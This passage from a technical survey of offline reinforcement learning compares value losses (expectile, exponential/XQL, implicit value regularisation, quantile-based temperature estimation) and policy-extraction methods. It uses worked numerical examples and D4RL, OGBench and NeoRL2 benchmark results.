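The third loss is f(u) = exp(αu) − αu, where a larger α means more weight on good actions. Its slope is zero when the average of exp(α(Q − V)) over the logged actions is one, which gives

V(s) = (1/α) log Σ μ(a|s) exp(αQ(s,a))

In the example at α = 1, the sum is 0.55 + 0.40e⁴ + 0.05e¹⁰ = 1,124, and V is its logarithm, 7.02. V approaches the logged average as α falls to zero and the best logged value as α grows. V is 2.97 at α = 0.2 and 9.40 at α = 5.

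Two policies are associated with the value 7.02. The implicit policy from the theorem has weights α|exp(α(Q − V)) − 1| / |Q − V|. It takes A 15% of the time, B 24% and C 61%, for an average value of 7.02. The Boltzmann policy multiplies each logged probability by exp(α(Q − V)). It takes C 98% of the time and B almost all the rest, for an average value of 9.88.

The gap between 9.88 and 7.02 is a penalty for leaving the log. Under the Boltzmann policy, log(π/μ) equals α(Q − V) for every action. Averaging both sides over that policy's actions gives

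V = average Q − (1/α) × KL divergence from μ

The KL divergence here is 2.85, and 9.88 − 2.85 = 7.02 up to rounding. So 7.02 is both the ordinary average value of the implicit policy and the value of the Boltzmann policy after a penalty for its distance from the logged policy. The Boltzmann policy is optimal when the objective includes this penalty, but the environment's reward doesn't include it, so V understates the reward that the Boltzmann policy would earn. Bootstrapping carries the penalties from later states back into earlier values, so the understatement accumulates along a trajectory.

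Unlike the effect of τ, the effect of α depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every value in the example doubles each expectile and quantile and leaves their implicit policies unchanged. With α = 1, the same doubling raises the exponential V from 7.02 to 17.0, which is 8.5 in the old units, so the same α now implies a policy further from the logged one.

### Extreme Q-learning

Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023) derived the same loss from statistics in *Extreme Q-Learning*. The largest of many independent draws from a distribution with thin tails tends to follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, much as averages tend towards a normal one. Q-learning takes a maximum in each update, so they argued that the errors in its targets should also be Gumbel-distributed. Fitting Gumbel errors by maximum likelihood gives the exponential loss, just as fitting normal errors gives squared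 error. They measured the errors of SAC during training on simulated robots and found that the Gumbel curve was a strong fit on Cheetah and Walker but a weaker one on Hopper. The derivation assumes independent errors, and they concede that this assumption is weaker for networks with shared parameters. The formula for V does not depend on the derivation, because the exponential loss has the same minimum whatever the distribution of the errors.

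XQL is IQL with the exponential loss in place of the expectile loss for V. Its temperature β equals 1/α.

| D4RL tasks (total score) | IQL | XQL, one setting per group of tasks | XQL, tuned per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine locomotion datasets | 692.4 | 725.3 | 752.9 |
| Six AntMaze datasets | 378.0 | 386.0 | 420.9 |
| Three kitchen datasets | 159.8 | 200.9 | 218.6 |

The gain is largest on the kitchen tasks, in which a robot arm operates appliances and cupboards. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues point out that XQL reports the best evaluation during training, which may explain part of its lead. The tuned temperatures range from 0.6 to 10 on the locomotion and AntMaze datasets, and someone with only a log has no reliable way to choose among them.

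#### Why the exponential is unstable

At α = 1 in the example, C makes up 5% of the logged actions but supplies 98% of the sum inside the logarithm, so in a small sample V depends heavily on how many times C occurs. If a state has 20 visits, there is a 36% chance that C appears in none of them, and V is then 3.16. With one C, V is 7.02, and with two it is 7.71. The expectiles at τ = 0.9 for the same three cases are 3.47, 4.36 and 5.84, a range about half as wide.

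An overestimate does more damage than a missing sample. If the critic's value for C jumped from 10 to 20 before V adjusted, the exponential term for C would be about 430,000, compared with about 1 for a typical action. The expectile loss would push V up in proportion to 0.9 × 15.64, or about 14.

Garg and colleagues stabilise training by capping the exponents and dividing the loss in each batch by its largest exponential term (with a floor on that divisor). The division prevents huge steps, but it also gives less weight to batches that contain very good actions, so V settles below the value in the formula. Larger batches helped. Some AntMaze runs still diverged at temperatures below 1, and layer normalisation in the value network made this less common. In separate tests with online training, about one run in six on two of the robots became unstable, and they restarted those runs.

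A higher temperature also makes training more stable, but *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the penalty then becomes so strong that it ties the policy's performance to that of the logged policy.

### Implicit value regularisation

The KL divergence is one of many ways to charge for distance from the log. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline RL with No OOD Actions*, start from the charge and derive the loss. They subtract λ f(π/μ) from the reward at every step, where λ sets the strength of the charge and f is now a function of the probability ratio. The value of a state becomes the average of Q − λ f(π/μ) over the policy's actions. The best policy for this altered problem is again a reweighted logged policy:

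π(a|s) = μ(a|s) × max{ g( (Q(s,a) − U(s)) / λ ), 0 }

Here g is an increasing function that follows from f, and U(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. U and V depend only on logged actions, so an algorithm can learn them without estimating μ or evaluating the critic at unlogged actions. This approach is called implicit value regularisation.

If f is the logarithm, the charge is the KL divergence, and the result is the exponential loss with λ = 1/α. They call that version exponential Q-learning. If f(x) = x − 1, the charge is the chi-squared divergence, which CQL also implies. This choice gives

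π(a|s) = μ(a|s) × max{ 1/2 + (Q(s,a) − U(s)) / (2λ), 0 }

The policy gives zero probability to actions worth less than U − λ. In the example with λ = 1, U is 1.22, and the policy takes B 76% of the time, C 24% of the time, and never takes A. Neither the expectile nor the exponential loss can give a logged action zero probability. Xu, Jiang and colleagues report that dropping actions in this way makes their algorithm, sparse Q-learning (SQL), more robust than IQL when a dataset contains many bad actions.

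To avoid training a third network, SQL assumes that the average ratio π/μ over the policy's own actions is 1, which makes V equal to U + λ. XQL does not need this approximation. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows that, because of it, SQL's V does not converge to the value of the original problem. In the example, the average ratio is 2.62. The exact V is 3.84, an average value of 5.47 minus a penalty of 1.62, but SQL's approximation gives 2.22, only slightly above the SARSA average of 2.1. SQL's V exceeds the SARSA average only when λ is small enough for the formula to discard some logged actions. In this example, the two are equal for any λ above 1.05.

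Xu, Jiang and colleagues also use the framework to explain why a larger τ can give worse results in IQL, even though in theory τ should be close to 1. They suggest that τ sets the strength of an implicit penalty for leaving the logged data, so a lower τ keeps the policy closer to that data. The limit of τ/(1 − τ) supports a version of this idea, although the expectile loss caps reweighting instead of penalizing it gradually.

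### Estimating the temperature from two quantiles

Because XQL is sensitive to its temperature β, *Quantile Q-Learning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate β for each state from the data. It assumes that the logged action values in a state satisfy Q = V − βG, where G follows a standard Gumbel distribution. G is below zero with probability 1/e, so Q is at or below V with probability 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%. Under this assumption, the V that minimizes the exponential loss is the 63.2% quantile of the logged values, and it can be found without an exponential. The 83.2% quantile lies 0.577β above V. The algorithm, QQL, fits both quantiles and divides the gap between them by 0.577 to get β.

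The assumption strongly restricts how action values are distributed in the log. A Gumbel distribution has one long tail, and in this model the tail points downwards, so most actions are fairly good and a few are very bad. An action 3β above V should occur about twice in a billion samples. In a log with a rare excellent action, the long tail points upwards instead. In the four-action example, the 63.2% and 83.2% quantiles are both 4, so the estimated temperature is zero, and C has no influence on either value.

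As evidence, Gao and colleagues added Gumbel noise to the output of a random network and found that the resulting values still looked Gumbel-distributed when actions came from a normal distribution. This test checks only whether added noise keeps its shape, so it doesn't show that real critics have such noise. Gao and colleagues also analyzed residuals on D4RL tasks.

On D4RL, QQL with one setting throughout did at least as well as XQL tuned separately for each dataset:

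| Average score | Locomotion | Adroit (robot hand) | Smallest AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQL, tuned per dataset | 83.7 | 40.6 | 83.8 |
| XQL, one setting per group of tasks | 75.5 | 38.6 | 69.6 |
| XQL, one setting for all tasks | 73.6 | 37.8 | 67.3 |
| QQL, one setting for all tasks | 85.6 | 48.3 | 84.9 |

XQL loses about ten points on locomotion and sixteen on AntMaze without tuning for each dataset. The AntMaze results cover only the smallest maze, where stitching matters least. QQL's results were less convincing on NeoRL2, a benchmark meant to resemble real systems more closely. It had the best score on a rocket-recovery task (83.2, against 81.1 for XQL). On a HalfCheetah task with a safety limit it scored 60.3, below XQL's 66.2, plain cloning's 70.2 and the logged trajectories' 73.6. QQL took 1.6 times as long to train as XQL.

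These results do not isolate the effect of the quantile estimate, because QQL's value loss also includes some actions from the learned policy, a technique known as mild generalisation. Its training is therefore not purely in-sample. Removing these actions clearly lowered the scores on the three datasets tested.

### The three losses on the same benchmark

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues compared the three losses on D4RL, changing only the loss for V. They first sampled actions from a model of the logged policy and took the one with the highest critic value. The expectile loss had the highest total score, the quantile loss also did well, and the exponential loss was unstable and scored lower. When they instead sampled from each loss's implicit policy, the scores fell, most likely because that policy still takes poor actions some of the time. In the example at τ = 0.9, it takes A 39% of the time.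 The implicit policy is useful for interpreting the critic's values, but it isn't necessarily the best policy to deploy.

The experiment by Hansen-Estruch and colleagues does not establish that a well-tuned exponential loss is worse. They used a temperature of 1 for locomotion and 2 for AntMaze, while the untuned version of XQL used 2 and 0.6. Their exponential critic was therefore less conservative than XQL on locomotion and more conservative in the mazes, where favouring rare good actions matters most. Their conclusion that the loss needs more tuning and more stabilising tricks is well supported, since Garg and colleagues reached the same one.

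The expectile loss remains a common choice. For example, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses it to train its reward critic.

### Quantiles over actions and quantiles over returns

The word "quantile" has two uses in reinforcement learning, and they lead to different behaviour. In the value losses above, each logged action has one value, its average return, and the quantile is taken over the values of the actions in a state. Distributional reinforcement learning models the full range of returns that a single action can produce when the environment or later decisions vary, so an upper quantile reflects good luck after taking that action.

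The gamble from the previous section returns 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so the 0.95-quantile of its returns is 10. An agent that ranks actions by this quantile prefers the gamble to the safe action worth 3. If both actions are equally common in the log, the 0.95-quantile of expected return over actions is instead 3, the value of the safe action.

The value model in *Learning While Deploying* takes a quantile over actions, although the paper's description suggests a quantile over returns. The paper motivates the model by arguing that the same state and action can lead to very different returns, and says that the method learns return distributions. In the equations, however, the value network predicts the distribution of Q(s,a) over the actions recorded in a state, where Q(s,a) is a single number from an ordinary critic trained with squared error. The target for Q uses the τ-quantile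 of this distribution at the next state. This gives the method the same protection against lucky transitions as IQL. But if one action sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, the critic averages the two outcomes, and the value network is trained only on the average. The model can distinguish a rare success from the failures only if they came from different actions, or from different states that the network treats as alike.

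The paper also proves that fitting the whole distribution and then reading off a quantile gives the same ideal value as fitting that quantile directly. Fitting the whole distribution lets τ change from state to state without retraining. The system lowers τ where the predicted distribution is spread out, on the assumption that spread indicates uncertainty. But spread can also mean that some recorded actions are much better than others, and in those states a lower τ discards the most improvement.

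On eight real manipulation tasks, the distributional model beat a scalar expectile, averaging 0.88 against 0.84 after offline training and 0.95 against 0.88 after further online training. The offline gain seems to come from adapting τ, since a version with τ fixed at 0.52, the average of the adaptive values, also scored 0.84. That average is close to the median, so the offline target was on average only slightly above the typical recorded action. During online training the base level of τ rose from 0.6 to 0.9, because new data could correct an overestimate.

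## Behaviour cloning and Q-learning as opposite failures

In the four-action example, a clone of the log earns 2.1, and a greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest critic value, earns 2. The clone does not use the evidence that C is worth 10, while the greedy policy relies on the critic's estimate of 14 for D, which no data support. Most offline methods fall between these two.

| Method | Value of s′ in the target | Actions the target relies on | Improvement on the log |
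|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | none | none | never |
| One-step method (SARSA critic) | 2.10 | logged | once, after training |
| IQL, τ = 0.9 | 4.36 | logged | in every target |
| IQL, limit as τ approaches 1 | 10 | logged | in every target |
| Q-learning | 14 | all | in every target |

A single improvement step can fail even with a perfect critic. On the five-junction route, the logged policy takes each correct turn 20% of the time, and the reward at the end is 1. Suppose the agent can also stop before the first junction for a certain reward of 0.3. A SARSA critic values the route at 0.0003, so the improved policy stops. If it continued, it would take every correct turn and earn 1, but the critic's estimate is for the old policy. A second round of evaluation and improvement would fix this. An expectile critic improves the policy while evaluating it, but only to a degree set by τ. It values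 the route at 0.16 at τ = 0.9, which is still below 0.3, and at 0.82 at τ = 0.99. The agent starts to prefer the route at about τ = 0.94.

The two ends of the table differ in how they treat actions missing from the log. Q-learning over-generalises because it relies on the critic's value for any action, logged or not, while cloning does not generalise because it uses no values for unlogged actions. IQL does not use them either, so raising τ can bring the value of s′ to 10 but never to 14. This avoids the critic's error here, but it would miss a real improvement if D were worth 14.

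Cloning also fails in unfamiliar states, which it is likely to reach on long tasks. A clone that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

### A bound with a cost at each end

In their 2019 paper on bootstrapping error, Kumar and colleagues put both failures into one inequality. Let Π be the set of policies that the training target may choose from, so that the target uses the highest average value that any policy in Π achieves in the next state. If Π contains only the logged policy, this is SARSA. If it contains every policy, this is Q-learning. After many rounds of training, the learned policy's average loss compared with the optimal policy satisfies

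loss ≤ γ C(Π) δ / (1 − γ)² + α(Π) / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the critic's fitting error averaged over the logged states, using, in each state, the policy in Π whose actions have the largest errors.

C(Π) measures how far the policies in Π can stray from the data. Let c(k) be a factor such that no sequence of k policies from Π reaches any state more than c(k) times as often as that state appears in the data. Then C(Π) = (1 − γ)² Σ kγᵏ⁻¹c(k). It equals 1 if Π contains only the policy that produced the data. If some policy in Π can reach a state with no data, C(Π) is infinite and the bound is useless.

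α(Π) measures what the restriction costs. It is the largest amount by which the best target within Π falls short of the unrestricted target when all later values are optimal.

The expectile target fits this framework, although the inequality is older than IQL. As the previous section showed, an expectile is the highest average value among policies that reweight the logged probabilities by factors whose ratio to one another is at most τ/(1 − τ). Those policies form a set Π that grows with τ. In the four-action example with γ = 0.9, the true target for the action leading to s′ is 9.

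| Policies in Π | Target | Shortfall | Largest ratio between reweighting factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged policy only | 1.89 | 7.11 | 1 |
| τ = 0.7 | 2.76 | 6.24 | 2.3 |
| τ = 0.9 | 3.92 | 5.08 | 9 |
| τ = 0.99 | 7.79 | 1.21 | 99 |
| Any mixture of A, B and C | 9 | 0 | no limit |

With each row, α falls and C can grow, because reweighting at every step lets a policy reach states that are rare in the log. Adding D to the last row would not reduce the shortfall, which is already 0, but it would include the critic's error of 12 on D in δ.

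At γ = 0.99, the inequality multiplies fitting errors by 9,900 and the shortfall by 100. These are worst-case factors, and nobody can measure C or α from a log alone, so the bound is useful for understanding the trade-off but not for choosing τ.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a small gridworld. The agent starts in the top-left corner and must reach the bottom-left one, but the logged policy walks to the bottom-right corner, with occasional random moves. They mapped the errors in the action values as training went on, for three choices of Π:

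1. With every policy allowed, large errors spread from rarely visited squares into the well-covered ones.
2. With only the logged policy allowed, errors spread less, but the values describe a policy that walks to the wrong corner.
3. With a carefully chosen set in between, the errors stayed in the poorly covered region, and the values were close to optimal elsewhere.

The third choice works because the random moves put some steps towards the goal into the data. Without them, the only options would have been the first two failures.

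They build the middle set by excluding every action that the logged policy takes with a probability below a threshold ε, and leaving the other probabilities free. The result depends heavily on ε. In the four-action example, ε = 5% keeps C and gives a target of 9, while ε = 6% excludes C and gives 3.6. They prefer this rule to keeping the new policy's probabilities close to the logged ones, which would force the new policy to be nearly random if the logged policy was.

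An expectile has a milder form of the same weakness. If the logged policy picks evenly among 100 actions, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0, V is 0.08 at τ = 0.9 and 0.5 at τ = 0.99.

### The evidence from implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov and colleagues compared methods from across the scale. In their U-shaped maze, SARSA failed while IQL came close to the optimal values. The benchmark totals show the same contrast on larger problems.

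| D4RL datasets (total score) | Cloning | One-step method | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six AntMaze | 100.2 | 125.3 | 303.6 | 378.0 |
| Nine locomotion | 466.7 | 684.6 | 698.5 | 692.4 |
| Three kitchen | 154.5 | not reported | 144.6 | 159.8 |
| Eight robot hand | 104.5 | not reported | 93.6 | 118.1 |

In AntMaze, behaviour cloning and the one-step method earned almost all their points in the smallest maze. CQL and IQL, which improve the policy repeatedly, both solved the medium mazes more than half the time. On the two large-maze datasets, IQL scored 87.1 in total and CQL scored 30.7.

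The last three methods score about the same on the locomotion tasks, where one improvement step is enough because the data already contain many good trajectories. Even cloning is competitive on the kitchen and robot-hand tasks, and it beats CQL on both. So the evidence for repeated improvement comes almost entirely from AntMaze. Kostrikov and colleagues varied τ in AntMaze and found that a large value was crucial.

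Later methods have passed these totals. *PIQL* (Han, Afifi and Marot, 2026) reports 500.0 on the same AntMaze datasets and 738.9 on locomotion, where it describes scores as largely saturated. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports 371.9 for a rerun of IQL on a revised version of the AntMaze data, and 481.1 for IDQL, which trains the same kind of critic but uses a more flexible policy. Much of the recent gain on this benchmark therefore has little to do with the value loss.

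OGBench leaves more room for improvement. In Ghanem and Ghogho's comparison on 20 tasks, IQL averages 6.6% and their n-step expectile method reaches 69.0%. IQL never succeeds on the two groups of cube-moving tasks. The two methods extract their policies differently, and the 69.0% includes a period of online training, so the gap can't be attributed to the critics alone.

### What a high τ costs

A high τ reduces accuracy even if the critic never evaluates an unlogged action, because its values for logged actions contain errors too. Suppose every logged action in a state is worth exactly 5, and the critic's errors follow a standard normal distribution. The correct V is 5 at any τ, but an upper expectile counts positive errors more heavily than negative ones. The balance condition gives these overestimates:

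| τ | Overestimate of V | Samples needed to match an average over 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 107 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 151 |
| 0.99 | 1.72 | 479 |

Bootstrapping can multiply this excess, as it does the excess from a maximum. With errors a tenth as large and γ = 0.99, the bias settles at 3.3 for τ = 0.7, 8.5 for τ = 0.9 and 17 for τ = 0.99. These figures assume equally good actions and fresh errors in every state, so they are close to the worst case. A larger gap between the best action and the others reduces the bias.

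The last column of the table shows a second drawback. At τ = 0.99, an action valued above V gets 99 times the weight of one valued below it, so the estimate depends mostly on a few samples. With normal errors, estimating V as precisely as a mean takes almost five times as much data.

Rare good actions make the estimate even noisier. At τ = 0.99, V is 3.95 if C never appears in 20 visits to the four-action state, 8.66 if it appears once, and 9.31 if it appears twice. At τ = 0.7, the same three cases give 2.52, 3.06 and 3.58.

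Rawat describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed actions and limiting noise from a finite sample. The right balance depends on the data. A high τ is most useful when good actions are rare, but that is also when there is the least evidence of their value. For example, if an action worth 1 makes up 5% of the log and the others are worth 0, V reaches 0.9 only at τ = 0.994.

### How the best τ varies

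Zhao and Chen trained IQL critics at τ = 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on each of 18 D4RL datasets and extracted a policy from every critic. In AntMaze, the rank correlation between τ and the policy's score was 0.92, so a higher τ almost always helped. On the medium locomotion datasets it was −0.40. Average values of the logged actions are already useful there, and a single half-trained policy may not vary its actions enough for an upper expectile to capture more than noise. On a dataset that mixes medium and expert running, the choice of τ made little difference. The highest τ gave the best policy on only 5 of the 18 datasets.

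Han and colleagues also found that IQL's scores varied considerably across τ = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on ten datasets.

Ghanem and Ghogho tested how the best τ depends on n, the number of logged steps in the target, using an expectile loss on Q itself. Longer targets contain more logged mistakes, so a higher τ should help more as n grows. The best τ tended to rise with n on a task of stacking three cubes, but showed no such trend in a giant ant maze.

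Raising τ above 0.5 sometimes increased success greatly. With one kind of policy, success rose from 0.0% to 64.5% on the cube task at n = 4, and from 7.8% to 53.8% in the maze at n = 16. However, τ = 0.99 was unreliable in the maze. Three of the four combinations of task and policy did best at n = 8, and none did best at n = 16. Ghanem and Ghogho suggest that long targets add noise, which an extreme expectile amplifies.

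They also expected the best τ to depend on data quality. Their ablation does not test that directly, because it varied τ, n, the task and the kind of policy. The contrast between AntMaze and medium locomotion in Zhao and Chen's results is better evidence, although those datasets also differ in task length and reward.

### Setting τ state by state

The best τ depends on the quality and quantity of the data, which both vary within a dataset, so several methods adjust τ automatically.

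*UNIQ* lowers τ where the data seem thin. It trains three copies of its value networks, measures how much they disagree in a state, and divides the result by a typical prediction error on held-out data. The more the copies disagree, the lower it sets τ(s). *UNIQ* averages 85.2 on the nine locomotion datasets, against 81.6 for IQL.

The design of UNIQ weakens the case that adaptive τ caused this gain. The critic's targets come from value networks with a fixed τ of 0.7, minus a penalty for disagreement. The adaptive τ(s) affects only a separate value network that helps weight actions during policy training. The penalty's strength also varies by dataset. In a single-seed test on one Hopper dataset, the strongest setting scored 13.7, against 59.3 for the full method.

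Zhao and Chen reproduced UNIQ with one configuration per group of tasks. It scored 699.7 on locomotion, slightly above IQL's 693.1, but only 151.5 on AntMaze, where IQL scored 371.9. It scored almost nothing in the medium and large mazes. A target built on τ = 0.7 with a further penalty may be too conservative to propagate a distant reward back to the start.

*PIQL* sets τ by comparing the learned policy with an estimate of the logged one. It raises τ when the two assign similar probabilities to the logged actions and lowers it when they diverge, keeping it between 0.5 and 1. Han and colleagues found that a separate τ for every state-action pair made training unstable, so they use the batch average, which tends to rise during training. *PIQL* also changes how the policy is trained, so its 122-point lead over IQL on AntMaze does not isolate the effect of τ.

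Zhao and Chen train four critics, each with a fixed τ (0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9), and mix their values with weights that depend on the state. The weights come from an asymmetry score, which for an exact expectile equals τ divided by the share of logged actions worth less than V. A second score reduces the weight of critics whose errors violate the balance condition.

In the four-action example, if all four critics have the same action values, their asymmetry scores are 1.09, 1.27, 1.45 and 0.95. The method drops critics with scores of 1 or less, so it would favour τ = 0.8 and ignore τ = 0.9, the only critic whose V exceeds B's value. With many actions whose values are evenly spread, the score peaks at about τ = 0.85. The score is a heuristic that favours moderately high expectiles and does not identify the best action.

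It worked well in the tests nonetheless:

| How τ is chosen | Locomotion | AntMaze | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for each group of tasks (IQL) | 693.1 | 371.9 | 173.5 |
| Best single τ for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 727.0 | 399.5 | 184.7 |
| Mixture with the same weights in every state | 728.2 | 365.9 | 170.6 |
| Mixture with weights that depend on the state | 732.8 | 404.1 | 184.2 |

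The state-dependent mixture performs about as well as the best single τ, which cannot be identified without testing policies in the environment. Most of the gain therefore comes from avoiding a τ that suits the dataset poorly. Varying the weights by state adds 38 points on AntMaze and 14 on the kitchen tasks, but less than 5 on locomotion. Zhao and Chen warn that the scores cannot reveal a bias that all the critics share. Training also takes 72 minutes instead of 43.

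### When cloning is the better choice

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when learning values is worth the trouble. They assume that no trajectory can earn more than 1 in total. Let C* be the smallest number such that the optimal policy visits no state-action pair more than C* times as often as the data do. It equals 1 when the optimal policy produced the data. Let |S| be the number of states, N the number of logged transitions and H = 1/(1 − γ) the effective length of the task. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the losses are at most

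cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

offline RL: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

The second bound applies to an algorithm that subtracts a penalty from the reward of each state-action pair, with smaller penalties for pairs that appear more often in the data.

Suppose H = 100 and |S|H/N = 0.01. With perfect data (C* = 1), cloning's bound is 0.01 and offline RL's is 0.11. With C* = 1.01, cloning's bound rises to 0.51, while offline RL's stays at 0.11. With more data, offline RL's bound would shrink towards zero, but cloning's would fall only to 0.5, because cloning converges to the logged policy and reproduces its mistakes. These are upper bounds, so the method with the better guarantee may not perform better on a given task.

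When C* = 1 and nothing else is assumed, no offline method can beat behaviour cloning in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. All of cloning's loss comes from states missing from the data, and a critic trained on the same data has no information about them either.

Exact optimality is rare, though, because human experts make mistakes. Even with a perfect expert, C* exceeds 1 if the task starts from different states after deployment. Kumar and colleagues identify two situations that favour offline RL.

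The first is a task with few critical states, which are states where only a few actions are good enough. A robot arm can approach an object in many ways but must grip it precisely, and a vehicle has plenty of room until it reaches a narrow doorway. On a walk along a cliff edge, by contrast, every state is critical. When few states are critical, rewards can show which of the many actions are good enough, while cloning uses its limited data to reproduce the expert's exact choices. If critical states make up at most a fraction 1/H of the steps, an offline RL method can match or beat cloning even on expert data. The proof assumes that the data contain every action in every state often enough, which is rarely true of expert data.

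The second is noisy data. Data with occasional mistakes includes what happens off the expert's path and how to recover, and a value-based method can learn from both. Under a coverage condition, the paper's guarantee for offline RL on noisy data grows with √H, while cloning's guarantee on an equal amount of expert data grows with H. With the paper's settings, the √H bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss if rewards are never negative, so it describes how the guarantee scales but doesn't usefully limit the loss.

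The experiments used CQL both with default settings and with settings tuned using only the logged data. The figures below are success rates on expert data.

| Task | Cloning | CQL, default | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium | 53.2% | 20.8% | 55.9% |
| AntMaze, medium, varied starting points | 55.2% | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| AntMaze, large | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robot arm, open and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% |
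| Robot hand, opening a door | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% |

Default CQL did worse than cloning on nine of the 11 expert datasets, while tuned CQL did better on eight. The comparison favoured cloning, because its scores come from the best checkpoint of each run. Even so, several of tuned CQL's leads are smaller than the variation between its three runs.

Noisy data made a much larger difference. On three robot-arm tasks, CQL trained on noisy expert data succeeded 86% to 92% of the time, while cloning an equal amount of clean expert data succeeded 15% to 33% of the time. This is the strongest evidence for learning values when people can easily collect imperfect data and record the rewards.

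Later theory has made cloning look better on long tasks. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that the amount of data cloning needs need not grow with the length of the task, provided that the total cost of a trajectory is bounded and the same policy network is used at every time step. This is compatible with the |S|H/N term above because Foster and colleagues count whole trajectories. If each trajectory has about H transitions, |S|H/N is |S| divided by the number of trajectories. Their result concerns how well a clone matches its expert, so it doesn't provide a way to outperform the expert.

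Imitation is harder when the expert's demonstrations are corrupted. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that, for some problems, any method that imitates offline from corrupted demonstrations needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(1 − η)ᴴ⁺¹ once the required accuracy is strict enough. Here η is the rate of corruption and H is the number of steps in the task, so the requirement grows exponentially with task length. At η = 0.1, the factor is about 215 for 50 steps and about 42,000 for 100. The theorem covers only methods that learn from demonstrations alone, so it does not apply to methods that also use rewards.

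Results on more realistic data are mixed. On NeoRL2, whose seven tasks draw on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, Han and colleagues report total scores of 435.0 for cloning, 396.7 for CQL and 426.2 for the logged data itself. CQL beats cloning on six of the seven tasks, but its total is lower because it scores 11.0 on a simulated glucose-control task where cloning scores 75.1. Six other methods score below 35 on that task, while TD3+BC, which adds a cloning term, scores 74.2.

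## Turning the critic into a policy

Policy extraction is the step that turns a critic, which only scores actions, into a policy that chooses them. The value loss determines how far the critic's values depart from those of the logged policy. Extraction then determines how far the new policy departs from the logged policy, and the two departures need not match.

In the four-action example, an expectile critic with τ = 0.9 gives the state s′ a value of 4.36, which is what its implicit policy would earn there. IQL does not deploy that policy. It multiplies the logged probabilities by exp(βQ) and rescales them, where β plays the part that α played in the exponential loss. The result depends on β:

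| β | A (0) | B (4) | C (10) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clone) | 55% | 40% | 5% | 2.10 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 47% | 11% | 2.92 |
| 0.23 | 27% | 49% | 24% | 4.36 |
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 9.88 |

The policy earns what the critic predicts only at β = 0.23. Suppose an earlier state offers a choice between moving to s′ and a certain reward of 3.5. With γ = 0.9, the critic values the move at 3.92, so the agent moves, but at β = 0.1 it then earns only 2.63. If the certain reward were 6, the agent would take it, although a policy with β = 1 would have earned 8.89 by moving. The critic's values are too high for the extracted policy when the extraction step improves on the logged policy less than the value loss does, and too low when it improves more.

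### Weighted cloning

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) clones the log but counts good actions more. The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), the amount by which it beats the value of its state. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of logged pairs (s, a).
2. Compute the advantage of each logged action.
3. Turn it into a weight, exp(β(Q − V)), usually with a cap.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the weighted average of log π(a|s).

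V scales every weight in a state by the same factor, so it changes how much the state counts in training but not which policy is best there. With V = 4.36 and β = 1, the average weight in the four-action state is about 14. If V came from the exponential loss with α = β, the average weight would be 1 in every state.

AWR evaluates the critic only at logged actions. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses AWR for that reason and because it keeps the policy inside the convex hull of the logged actions. The paper trains V without Q, so it uses V(s′) − V(s) as the advantage. If transitions are random, this credits actions for lucky ones, the same bias that affects V-only critics.

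### A policy gradient with a cloning penalty

DDPG+BC and TD3+BC add a behaviour cloning term to the two actor-critic algorithms. The policy maximises the average over logged pairs of

Q(s, m(s)) + c log π(a|s)

where m(s) is the policy's central action in state s, a is the logged action and c is the strength of the cloning term. The critic scores m(s), and its gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the score most. The update moves m(s) in that direction, while the cloning term pulls it back towards a.

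This method evaluates the critic at unlogged actions, because m(s) is rarely a logged action. If the critic is an already trained SARSA or IQL critic, errors at these actions can mislead the policy but cannot change the learned values. TD3+BC also uses the policy's action in the critic's target, so errors can spread through bootstrapping.

In the throttle example, the critic's value rises by 5 per unit of throttle. If the logged settings average 0.4 and the policy is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, log π falls by half the squared distance between the policy's mean and the logged action. The best mean is then 0.4 + 5/c, where c is the weight on the cloning term. This is 0.6, the highest logged setting, when c = 25, and 0.9, well outside the data, when c = 10. A ReLU critic keeps growing almost linearly there, so only the cloning term limits how far the policy moves. Doubling the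 rewards doubles the shift, so TD3+BC divides Q by its average absolute value.

The cloning term can also hurt the policy when the critic is right. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the logged action is not the best one and the weight on Q is finite, the trained policy stays short of the optimum. At the optimum, the critic's gradient is zero but the cloning term still pulls towards the logged action, so the policy settles between the two. The paper tests this on a problem with two-dimensional actions, where the value of an action is minus its squared distance from (0, 0) and the logged actions cluster around (2, 2). Three common forms of the cloning penalty all stopped short of (0, 0). If the objective is λQ minus the squared distance to the logged action, the solution is 2/(1 + λ) in each coordinate, which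 is 1 for λ = 1 and 0.5 for λ = 3.

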